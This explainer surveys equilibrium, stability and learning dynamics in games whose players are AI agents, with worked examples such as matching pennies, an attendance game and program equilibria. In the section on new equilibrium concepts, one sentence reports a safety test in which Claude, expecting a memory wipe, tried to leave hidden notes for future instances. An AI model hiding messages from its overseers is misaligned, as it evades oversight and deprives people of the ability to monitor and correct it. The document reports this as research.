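# Equilibrium and stability when most participants are AI agents

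## What do equilibrium and stability mean, and what do they assume about the participants?

In economics and game theory, an equilibrium is a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behavior. Stability is the tendency of a group to reach such a state and to return to it after a disturbance. Economists use both ideas to predict what many people with separate aims will do, such as the price at which a market settles, the spread of traffic over a road network, or the adoption of a technical standard. These predictions rely on assumptions about the participants, who until recently were nearly always people or firms run by people.

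Firms and individuals now hand some of these decisions to AI agents, software systems that pursue a goal with little human direction. Some are learning algorithms, which try out actions and shift towards those that produce better results. Others are language-model agents, which use a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to pick each action after reading a prompt and a record of past events. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) ask whether models of human behaviour still predict what happens when such agents trade and compete. They caution against simply relabelling the humans in existing models as AI agents, partly because slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow when everyone is responding to everyone else.

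### Games, strategies and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. A pure strategy picks one definite action, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, as when an inspector audits at random. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies.

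A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to all the rest. Write sᵢ for player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ for everyone else's and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The condition is then

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put the same thing as an announcement test: if all players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for anyone. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium, although both would earn more if both cooperated.

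Two related concepts matter for AI agents. In a correlated equilibrium, each player privately receives a suggested action from a shared source, and no player gains by departing from it as long as the others follow theirs. A traffic light, for example, coordinates drivers in this way. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced the quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. In its usual form, the probability that a player picks an action with expected payoff v is proportional to exp(βv), where β measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Choice is uniformly random at β = 0 and approaches a best response as β grows.

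### Existence, stability and selection

People often say that a system "has an equilibrium" as though that settled what will happen. It leaves two further matters open.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. Suppose two children each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side, so the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomising. If both toss their coins, neither can do better by choosing a side any other way, so this is the equilibrium.

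Nash's proof does not address stability, which concerns whether participants reach an equilibrium. Holt and Roth distinguish several readings of equilibrium. In one, it is consistent advice to players who can calculate everything for themselves. In another, it is a possible resting point of a process in which people keep adjusting to each other in search of better results. Only the second involves time, and it needs a learning dynamic, a rule by which participants revise their strategies as they gain experience. An equilibrium can fail as a resting point. If every driver in a country tossed a coin each morning to choose a side of the road, neither side would be safer, so universal coin-tossing is an equilibrium. But if slightly more than half the drivers began to favor the right, the right would become the better side for everyone, and drivers would not return to tossing coins.

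Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which one a population will reach. Theorists have tried to solve it with mathematics alone. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that as players' errors shrink to zero, the logit form of their quantal response equilibrium singles out one Nash equilibrium in almost any game. In practice, selection often depends on history and on what people expect each other to do.

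### Six people and an event

*When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to illustrate these ideas with arithmetic. Six people decide whether to attend an event. Person 1 values it at 1, person 2 at 2, and so on up to person 6. Anyone who attends receives their own value, plus b for each other attendee, minus a price p. Anyone who stays home receives 0. A person attends if the payoff from attending is at least 0.

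Take b = 0.5 and p = 4.4, and suppose that persons 3 to 6 attend. Person 3 meets three others and receives 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1, which is enough to make attending worthwhile. Persons 4, 5 and 6 receive 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1. If person 2 also attended, they would meet four others and receive 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4, and person 1 would receive −1.4 by joining instead. Nobody would gain by changing only their own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

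The group also reaches this equilibrium from any starting point. Suppose everyone first expects nobody else to come. Then only persons 5 and 6, whose own values exceed 4.4, will come. After seeing those two come, person 4 expects a payoff of 4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6 and joins, while person 3 still expects −0.4. With three people there, person 3 expects 0.1 and joins, and the process stops. Now suppose everyone first expects all the others to come. Person 2 expects 2 + 2.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 and comes, but person 1 expects −0.9 and stays away. Without person 1, person 2's payoff is −0.4, so person 2 drops out in the next round, leaving persons 3 to 6. Since expecting more company never makes anyone less willing to come, every other set of first expectations leads to a path between these two. The group therefore always settles on persons 3 to 6 within three rounds, so this equilibrium is stable and is the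 one selected.

Raise b to 1.5 and p to 6.5, and they come apart. If nobody attends, even person 6 would get 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 by going alone, so an empty room is an equilibrium. If everybody attends, person 1 gets 1 + 7.5 − 6.5 = 2 and the others get more, so a full room is an equilibrium too. Every one of the six prefers the full room. Which they get depends on what they expect, and the expectation of a single other attendee is enough to fill it:

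| Round | What people go by | Who attends | Payoffs that newcomers reckon on | Best payoff among those still at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each expects one other attendee | 5, 6 | person 5: 0; person 6: 1 | person 4: −1 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 came | 4, 5, 6 | person 4: 0.5 | person 3: −0.5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 and 6 came | 2 to 6 | person 3: 1; person 2: 0 | person 1: −1 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 came | everybody | person 1: 2 | none |

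Whether the room fills depends on person 5, who is exactly indifferent in round 1 and comes only because of the rule that a payoff of 0 is enough. At a price of 6.4, person 5 gains 0.1 and the room fills even without the rule. At 6.6, person 5 loses 0.1 and stays home, while person 6 comes, finds nobody else there, and does not return. With the same expectation, raising the price by 0.2 leaves the room empty instead of full.

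Stability also depends on the timing of adjustment. Suppose the price is 6.4 and person 6 enters the empty room by mistake. If person 6 reconsiders first, they leave and the room is empty again. If person 5 reacts first and joins, the others follow until the room is full. If both react at the same moment, person 6 leaves just as person 5 arrives. They swap back the next time, and can keep missing each other indefinitely. The payoffs are identical in all three cases, so stability depends on how the players adjust as well as on the game itself.

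Small errors can also spread from one person to another. In the first version of the game, if people responded to payoffs with β = 1 and the other three were certain to come, person 6 would attend about 96 per cent of the time, but person 3, who gains only 0.1, would attend about 52 per cent. Person 3's absences then lower the expected payoff of each of the others by about 0.24, which makes them less likely to attend too. Holt and Roth note that in some laboratory games this kind of feedback moves behaviour to the opposite end of the range from the only Nash equilibrium.

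### Five assumptions about the participants

The arithmetic worked because the six people had certain qualities that a reader assumes without noticing. Five such assumptions matter most when AI agents replace people: participants have stable goals, they hold correct beliefs about one another, they choose independently, each is too small to affect the whole system, and adjustment is slow enough for someone to correct it. Not every equilibrium argument needs all five. For example, the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not mention size or speed. But the standard account of competitive markets depends on size, and speed determines how much harm a bad adjustment does before anyone can step in.

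Person 3's value was 3 in every round. Had it fallen to 2.8, person 3 would have stayed at home and the equilibrium would have been different. Human tastes usually change slowly compared with prices, but there is evidence that language models' preferences shift with the task they are given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairwise choices as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. Over more than 1.2 million decisions, the broad ordering of outcomes remained stable. But the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. In the part of the study that ranked countries, the smallest model was the least sensitive to context and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive,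 so more capable models may not have more stable preferences.

A related difficulty is that an agent acting for someone else may judge that person's preferences inconsistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models' numerical judgments of what a person would want in flights, apartments and hotels, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. People are inconsistent too, and these results suggest that replacing them with AI agents would not supply the consistent optimisers that textbook models assume.

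Each of the six also had to end up with correct beliefs about who else was coming. According to Liu and colleagues, economists' usual solution presumes that all participants share a model of the situation, process the same information and work out the same answer. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) relied on a milder condition, the common prior assumption, under which people's probability judgments differ only because their information differs. Shared customs and repeated experience get humans some way towards this, though not always. Holt and Roth report that behaviour in many experimental games quickly converges to equilibrium, but that equilibrium remains a poor predictor in others.

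There is much less evidence about AI agents. In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh note that few researchers have examined whether AI systems hold stable and well-calibrated beliefs, how they update them, or what they believe about the beliefs of others. When Liu and colleagues gave an enlarged version of the attendance game to 50 language-model agents, the agents' forecasts stayed scattered. Copies of the same model might have an advantage over strangers, though, because each could in principle predict the others from what it would do itself.

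That advantage would make errors less independent. Human errors are partly independent because people differ in upbringing, information and temperament, and independent errors tend to cancel. If each of a hundred people independently has a one-in-ten chance of misjudging a price, about ten will do so, and almost never more than twenty. If a program misjudges a particular input, a hundred copies of it will all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh write that prices can still reflect what people want despite AI shoppers' mistakes if those mistakes average out to zero and are independent of each other, and if the market is large. They expect copying within and between firms to make AI errors more correlated than human errors.

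A large market matters because each buyer then has little effect on the price and can take it as given, as a household does when it buys bread. Vernon Smith's experiments produced competitive outcomes with surprisingly few traders, none of whom directly knew the others' costs, although economists had long believed that such outcomes required very large numbers of well-informed traders. Markets of humans have therefore not had to meet this assumption strictly. With AI agents, it is hard to decide what counts as one participant. A million shoppers who delegate to a single model look like a million small buyers, but if the developer changes the model and all their purchases shift on the same afternoon, they in effect move the price as one very large buyer would.

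The assumption that economists write down least often is about how fast participants act. Holt and Roth describe how American appellate judges competed for law clerks by making offers a little earlier than their rivals, until they were hiring students two years ahead based on first-year grades. Each step was a sensible response to the others, but the result suited hardly anyone. The process was slow enough for people to notice it, complain and attempt several reforms. The latest was a year-long moratorium on hiring that ended in September 2003, which Holt and Roth doubted would be enough. Software can go through a similar series of moves before anyone notices. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which trading algorithms probably made worse.

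### The case for new equilibrium concepts

If the assumptions hold approximately, economists can keep their concepts and add noise or correlation. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents may also be able to do things in a game that human players cannot do and that the standard definitions do not cover.

AI agents may be able to read each other's source code, which can make new equilibria possible. Suppose two players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can inspect the other before it acts. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other program would then defect. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it never is in the ordinary one-shot game. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium. It assumes that the code each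 player shows is the code that runs, and that reading the code reveals what it will do, which is hard to achieve for a language model with billions of parameters.

Memory raises a different problem. An agent might gain an advantage by choosing not to record something, or might leave messages for later copies of itself. Hadfield and Koh report that in a safety test, Anthropic's model Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances. Theorists have disagreed for decades about what a player should believe, and even what it means to play optimally, when it cannot tell whether it has faced the same decision before. This was mostly a theoretical puzzle when the players were human, but it is a normal situation for software that starts afresh with each session.

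Players may also come to choose their goals. An agent could adopt different preferences for the next period because they would better serve its present aims, as a negotiator might wish to be more stubborn. Choosing the payoffs that define the game would then be a move within it. There is only scattered evidence for these three possibilities, and Hadfield and Koh present them as research questions.

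A more modest proposal is to loosen the old concepts. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) treats equilibrium as a possible outcome of learning. Where behaviour never settles, it replaces the single resting point with a statistical equilibrium, which is a distribution over the states that a system keeps revisiting. The two people who kept missing each other at the event would be in a statistical equilibrium. Nash's own concept may also remain more useful than expected. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proved that agents which reason in a certain Bayesian way eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games.

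Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, tested an equilibrium concept that allows players both to make mistakes and to correlate their choices. Nash and quantal response equilibrium assume that players randomise independently, while correlated equilibrium allows correlation but no mistakes. Under the new concept, players may follow suggestions that are slightly worse than their best alternative. The researchers collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six OpenAI models in twelve simple games for which records of human play already existed. They then measured how far each concept's best-fitting prediction was from observed behaviour, with 0 as a perfect fit. For human play, the new concept scored 0.004 and quantal response equilibrium scored 0.009. For games between AI models, the scores were 0.235 and 0.243.

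Allowing for correlation improved the fit for pairs of AI models by only 3 per cent, and some improvement was to be expected because the new concept has more adjustable parameters. The gap between the AI and human figures is far more striking. Part of it probably arises because the human figures average over groups of subjects, which smooths out extremes, while each AI figure describes one pairing of models. Still, a concept that describes the human players almost perfectly leaves a much larger share of the models' behaviour unexplained, even with its parameters fitted separately to each pairing.

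## Do agents that learn from play reach an equilibrium?

The models in that last experiment made one-shot decisions, so they couldn't adjust to each other. Agents whose job is to trade or compete would meet many times. Economists often defend Nash equilibrium in such settings by arguing that players will eventually reach it through experience, without having to calculate it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes this argument as informal and notes that no known learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Learning does reach one in some families of games, but in others the average of play over time approaches an equilibrium while play itself moves away from it.

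### Matching pennies under a standard learning rule

The two children with coins make a good test case. The winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1. One child, the matcher, wins when the faces match, and the other, the switcher, wins when they differ. Both adjust by multiplicative weights, one of the most studied learning rules. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × the payoff that action would have earned), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The step size η sets how fast the player reacts. We assume each child sees the other's probabilities instead of a single toss, which keeps luck out of the example.

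In this example, the matcher starts by showing heads with probability 0.6, the switcher starts with probability 0.5, and η is 0.5. In round 1 the matcher expects a payoff of 0 from either face, so it keeps its probabilities unchanged. The switcher expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 from heads and +0.2 from tails. Its new weights are 0.5 × exp(−0.1) = 0.452 for heads and 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553 for tails, which rescale to a 0.450 probability of heads. In round 2 the switcher is therefore more likely to show tails, and the matcher begins to shift towards tails too.

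| Round | Matcher's chance of heads | Switcher's chance of heads | Matcher's average so far | Switcher's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.401 | 0.592 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.365 | 0.576 | 0.429 |
| 5 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 0.553 | 0.414 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.510 | 0.472 | 0.422 |
| 12 | 0.573 | 0.778 | 0.454 | 0.518 |
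| 15 | 0.845 | 0.530 | 0.519 | 0.545 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. By round 15, play has circled that point once, and the matcher's probability of heads is 0.345 away from one half, up from 0.1. Play circles because the matcher shifts toward the side the switcher favors, while the switcher shifts away from the side the matcher favors. With infinitely small steps the path would be a closed loop, but each finite step follows the loop's tangent and lands slightly outside it, so play drifts outward.

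According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), multiplicative weights also fails to stay within a reasonable range of equilibrium in almost all other two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Play moves toward the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium uses every action. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) reports that under a random version of the rule, actual behaviour concentrates around deterministic choices. For example, if the equilibrium is for each player to show heads or tails with equal probability, a player would usually be almost certain to show one particular face.

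Learning can become chaotic in games with more actions. A theorem from the early twentieth century limits smooth motion in two dimensions to settling down, cycling, or a mixture of both. Two players with two actions each have only two probabilities to adjust, so the theorem applies if they adjust continuously. With three actions each, there are four probabilities, and the theorem no longer rules out chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting point grow until nobody can predict the path far ahead. Researchers found chaotic learning in rock–paper–scissors in 2002. Milionis and colleagues cite a proof that even the replicator dynamics, the continuous version of multiplicative weights, can follow arbitrarily complex paths in two-player games.

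### What low regret guarantees

The averages in the table stay much closer to one half than play does because of how the rule updates each player's odds. Each round changes the logarithm of one player's odds of showing heads in proportion to how far the other player's probability of heads is from one half. If the matcher had leaned towards heads on average, the switcher's odds would have drifted steadily towards tails. Over the first 14 rounds the switcher's log-odds moved by only 0.12, so the matcher's average over those rounds must be within 0.005 of one half.

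A more general account uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight. Showing heads in all of the first 14 rounds would have earned the matcher 1.29. The matcher's expected earnings were 0.28, so the regret is 1.01, or about 0.07 a round. The switcher's regret is about 0.03 a round. A no-regret rule is one whose average regret falls to zero over time, whatever the opponents do. Multiplicative weights is a no-regret rule if the player shrinks the step size appropriately over time. With a fixed step size η, payoffs between −1 and 1, and n actions, the standard guarantee is that average regret after T rounds is at most ln(n)/(ηT) + η/2. For the two children, the second term alone is 0.25, much higher than the average regret of either child.

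In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε. Then against the second player's average strategy, no fixed strategy would earn the first player more than ε above what they actually earned on average, and the same holds with the players swapped. Adding the two inequalities cancels the actual earnings, because the game is zero-sum, and shows that neither player could gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs.

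This guarantee applies to average play over a long period, not to play on any particular day. Over a year, the children would play heads and tails in nearly equal numbers, but on a given afternoon one of them might strongly favor one side, and an opponent could exploit that. Milionis and colleagues point out that good time-averages can coexist with play that diverges, repeats itself or is formally chaotic.

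Outside zero-sum games the earnings no longer cancel, and no-regret learning leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution D over joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action:

E[uᵢ(a)] ≥ E[uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every action a′ᵢ, with a drawn from D.

When D is the record of past play, the difference between the two sides for the best a′ᵢ is the player's average regret. So if every player's average regret goes to zero, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out far fewer patterns of play than an ordinary correlated equilibrium, because players must decide whether to depart from the suggested action before hearing it rather than after.

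The no-regret condition can be weak, as two programs that play rock–paper–scissors in step show. Both throw rock, then paper, then scissors, and repeat, so every round is a tie worth 0. A program that switched to playing only one move would win, lose and tie equally often, which also averages 0, so neither program has any regret. Yet either could win every round by noticing the pattern.

### Games in which play itself settles

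Some games have a structure that prevents this circling. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. The six-person attendance game is a potential game. Its potential is the sum of the attendees' own values minus the prices they pay, plus b for each pair of attendees. In the first version, with b = 0.5 and a price of 4.4, the potential is 2.7 when persons 5 and 6 attend, 3.3 when person 4 joins and 3.4 when person 3 joins. Starting from a full room, it rises from 2.1 to 3.0 when person 1 leaves, and to 3.4 when person 2 leaves. The potential rises whenever one player changes action and gains, and there are finitely many combinations of actions, so these changes must eventually stop at a combination where nobody can gain by changing alone.

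The climb in potential may stop at a local peak instead of the highest one. In the second version, with b = 1.5 and a price of 6.5, the empty room has a potential of 0 and the full room 4.5, with a dip to −0.5 between them. The argument also requires people to move one at a time, or in small enough steps. At a price of 6.4, persons 5 and 6 could swap places indefinitely because they reacted at the same moment. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2017 result that multiplicative weights with a fixed step size can produce cycles and chaos in congestion games, a class of potential games about users who share roads or servers.

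A potential with its sign reversed is an example of a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every moment until a system comes to rest, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Finding such a function lets mathematicians prove that a system settles without tracing each path.

In monotone games the distance from equilibrium can serve as this quantity. Write vᵢ(x) for the extra payoff that player i would get from a small increase in their own action when everyone plays x. The game is monotone if, for any two sets of actions x and y,

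Σᵢ (vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0.

Loosely, the more players raise their actions, the less they gain from raising them further, once all players' effects on each other are counted. If the sum is strictly negative whenever x and y differ, there is at most one equilibrium, and players who move in small steps towards higher payoffs approach it.

Suppose two growers bring q₁ and q₂ tonnes to a market where the price is 12 minus the total, and growing costs nothing. In equilibrium, each brings 4 tonnes. If they start at 6 and 4, and each changes output every round by a tenth of its marginal profit, they move to 5.6 and 3.8, then to 5.3 and 3.68. The pair's squared distance from equilibrium falls from 4 to 2.6 to 1.8, even though the second grower moves away from 4 at first.

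For matching pennies the sum is exactly zero, which puts the game on the borderline. Nothing pulls the children's play back towards equilibrium, so even small overshoots accumulate. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium to actual play, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ, rises from 0.02 in round 1 to 0.09 in round 8 and 0.32 in round 15.

Changing the update rule can reverse this. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) presents a version in which players look ahead to a best response before they update. In zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the same divergence falls every round until play is close to the equilibrium, and play then converges to it. This helps a designer who controls both players, but an agent sent into a market seldom knows whether the others use the same rule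 or whether the game is zero-sum.

### The search for a rule that works in every game

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell gave a simple reason why it is hard to find a learning rule that always leads to Nash equilibrium. They called a learning dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on the other players' behavior and the player's own payoffs, but not on the others' payoffs. Nearly all realistic rules are uncoupled, since a firm rarely knows its rivals' profits in detail. They proved that no uncoupled dynamic that is smooth, deterministic and guided only by current play converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. The result depends on these conditions, and in 2006 they described a random uncoupled procedure that does converge, though only to approximate equilibria.

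Milionis and colleagues dropped the requirement that players not know each other's payoffs. Their impossibility theorem covers any continuous rule that maps the current mixed strategies to the next ones without randomness or memory, even a rule with full knowledge of the game. They asked for a rule whose long-run behaviour consists of exactly the Nash equilibria, meaning that every equilibrium is chain recurrent and no other point is. A point is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

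Their counterexample is a game with two players and three actions each. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria, and so are the mixtures that join each of them to the next. Together they form a closed loop: row 1 with column 1, row 1 with column 3, row 2 with column 3, row 2 with column 2, row 3 with column 2, row 3 with column 1, and back to the start. Unlike the space of all mixed strategies, this loop has a hole, so play cannot flow smoothly on to it from every starting point. If it did, the flow would shrink a solid object on to a ring without tearing it, which is topologically impossible.

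The game is degenerate, meaning that it has ties between payoffs that almost any small change would break. For non-degenerate games, Milionis and colleagues gave a rule that works, which moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium and slows to a stop wherever no player could gain by changing strategy. They also showed that the theorem does not depend entirely on ties if the target is the set of approximate equilibria, because that set has the same hole in slightly altered versions of the game. These versions make up a non-negligible share of all games. On payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, computations found the hole for tolerances up to about 0.09, and it closes before 0.12.

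Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom helped prove the theorem, narrow its meaning in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They note that a rule that moves straight toward one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game, even the degenerate one. The theorem rules out a stricter kind of convergence, in which every equilibrium is a resting point and a Lyapunov function assigns the same value to all connected equilibria. It leaves open whether a sensible rule could meet a weaker standard, and leaves the question entirely open for non-degenerate games.

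A rule that goes straight to the equilibrium is not a model of learning, because it requires knowing the equilibrium in advance. Biggar and colleagues argue that this is the real obstacle. They call a rule locally tractable if a computer can work out each step in polynomial time, that is, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The number of steps may still be enormous. Every known rule that always converges to an equilibrium fails this test. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable rule converged in all games, then P = PPAD. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, so P = PPAD would mean that computers can solve all of them in polynomial time, which most specialists doubt.

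Biggar and colleagues proved the conjecture for the straight-line rule. If a program could quickly compute the rule's next step, one could run it once from any point and then search the line along which play moves for an equilibrium. They showed that this search takes only polynomial time, so the program would make it possible to find equilibria quickly, which is unlikely. A more elaborate family of rules would have an equally unlikely consequence, and so would any rule supplied with an easily computed Lyapunov function.

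The general conjecture is unproved, and they also explained why it may stay so for some time. They showed that, unless P = PPAD, no proof can succeed if it relies only on asking what step the rule takes from chosen points. An opponent can always answer with steps that the prover could have computed anyway, and afterwards exhibit a convergent rule that fits all the answers. Biggar and colleagues would rather predict the attractors of learning, the sets of states that play is drawn towards, and compute how likely play is to reach each one from a given range of starting points.

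### Learning an opponent's strategy

All these obstacles concern players who adjust probabilities. The impossibility theorem explicitly does not cover rules that use the history of play. A language-model agent with a transcript in its prompt can instead guess what kind of opponent it faces and plan accordingly. Kang's case for convergence, the strongest one, relies on this ability and starts from a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer.

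Kalai and Lehrer studied players who meet in the same game repeatedly. A strategy specifies an action after every possible history of play. Each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. Kalai and Lehrer assumed that these beliefs contain a grain of truth, so that nothing a player considers impossible can happen. Predictions then become accurate as play goes on, and best responses to accurate predictions are close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Although the opponent is learning too, its learning rule is a fixed map from histories to actions, so there is something constant to learn.

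John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the two requirements can conflict: players often cannot both learn to predict each other and respond optimally after every possible history. In matching pennies, each child might consider a certain collection of rules that the other could be following. The best reply to such beliefs tends to be more sophisticated than the rules in the collection, so a child who plays it does something the other has not allowed for. A larger collection only calls for more sophisticated replies.

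Thomas Norman's 2022 repair requires players to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, so mistaken beliefs about histories that never occur do no harm. This restores convergence except in a class that Norman called MM* games. A game is MM* if, for every player, the best payoff from openly committing to one definite action is lower than the payoff the player can be sure of when opponents do their worst and everyone may randomise. After a player commits, opponents choose their own best replies and settle any ties against that player. In matching pennies, the commitment payoff is −1 and the guaranteed payoff is 0 for both players, so the convergence result does not cover the game.

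Kang adopts both Norman's repair and the exclusion, and describes the excluded games, intuitively, as those without a pure equilibrium. The convergence theorem therefore does not cover the game in which simple learning rules fail most clearly, or other contests in which each side has to be unpredictable.

Kang adds a more realistic account of how a language model decides. Kalai, Lehrer and Norman assumed that players respond optimally, or nearly so, to their whole set of beliefs. Studies of language models find that their choices follow less neatly from their stated probabilities and look more like random draws. Kang therefore models an agent that draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, with a probability equal to its current belief in it, and then plays a best response as if that hypothesis were true. On payoffs between 0 and 1, this loses at most the chance that two independent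 draws would disagree, 1 − Σp². An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one hypothesis and gives 10 per cent to another loses at most 0.18. At 99 per cent the limit is about 0.02. The loss shrinks to zero as evidence accumulates, so Norman's argument still holds.

Under the resulting theorem, play eventually comes, with probability one, within any chosen margin of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem does not establish how long this takes or which equilibrium results, and a repeated game usually has many, some much worse for the players than others. In the version for agents that draw hypotheses, each agent must also choose from a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy, and experience must eventually single out that strategy or one with the same consequences.

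This last condition matters most. Kang verifies it for menus of eight deterministic strategies, assuming that the opponent follows the one labelled the cooperative equilibrium. But when two such agents meet, the opponent also draws hypotheses and plans afresh each round. It may not follow any strategy on a short menu, and Nachbar's objection was that good responders tend to fall outside the lists their opponents consider.

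### Tests with two copies of one model

Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five repeated games. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they were:

- Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones;
- a promotions game between two brands;
- the Samaritan's dilemma, in which help tempts its recipient to shirk;
- a "lemons" market, in which a seller can pass off poor quality on a buyer.

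Two fresh copies of the model played each other for at least 200 rounds, and from then on the game continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Kang ran every combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

Each copy used one of three decision rules. Under the first, the model chose an action directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. Under the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then chose an action based on that prediction. Under the third, which follows the theory, it picked the opponent's likely strategy from a menu. Ordinary code then simulated several possible plans against that strategy and played the first move of the best one.

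In the first experiment, Kang counted a round as a success if the two actions matched either a one-shot equilibrium or the cooperative path of a chosen repeated-game equilibrium. All three rules scored 100 per cent in every game, except that direct choice scored 0 in the lemons market. The test is lenient because two of the four possible outcomes count as successes in four of the five games, so players who tossed coins would score about 50 per cent in those games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count.

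The second experiment tested only for the cooperative path. Players cooperate in a repeated game for fear of losing future gains. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round, a lone defector gets 5, and mutual defection gives 0. If a single defection ended cooperation for good, a player would cooperate when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, where δ is the chance of another round, so δ would have to be at least 0.4. A player who looks only one round ahead defects whatever δ is. The third experiment repeated the second but hid the payoffs, so the agents had to learn them from noisy private results.

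| Game | Cooperative path | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Infer a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Coordinate as the prompt specifies | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15.0 | 99.5 / 72.7 |
| Promotions | Take turns to discount | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.6 | 100 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan's dilemma | One helps, the other works | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 4.5 | 99.5 / 79.1 |
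| Lemons market | Good quality, and the buyer buys | 0 / 10.0 | 0 / 5.0 | 100 / 75.0 |

*Percentage of rounds on the cooperative path, with payoffs known / with payoffs hidden.*

The gap between the last column and the others is very large, and Kang reads it as support for the theory that agents that infer strategies and plan ahead can sustain cooperation, while short-sighted ones cannot. That reading is fair for the prisoner's dilemma, but it does not explain the failures in Battle of the Sexes, where every step on the cooperative path is already the best reply to the other player's step. A short-sighted agent that correctly expected its partner to follow the path would have followed it too, so the failures must have come from the model's predictions or its handling of the prompt.

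The set-up also contributed a lot to these successes. In the second and third experiments, the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told each copy to expect it strongly from the other. Both copies began with beliefs that matched, and the code calculated that cooperation was the best reply. Kang acknowledges that the second experiment tests whether agents can carry out a target once they hold favourable beliefs. How independent agents would come to share such beliefs is a separate question, and probably the harder one for a market.

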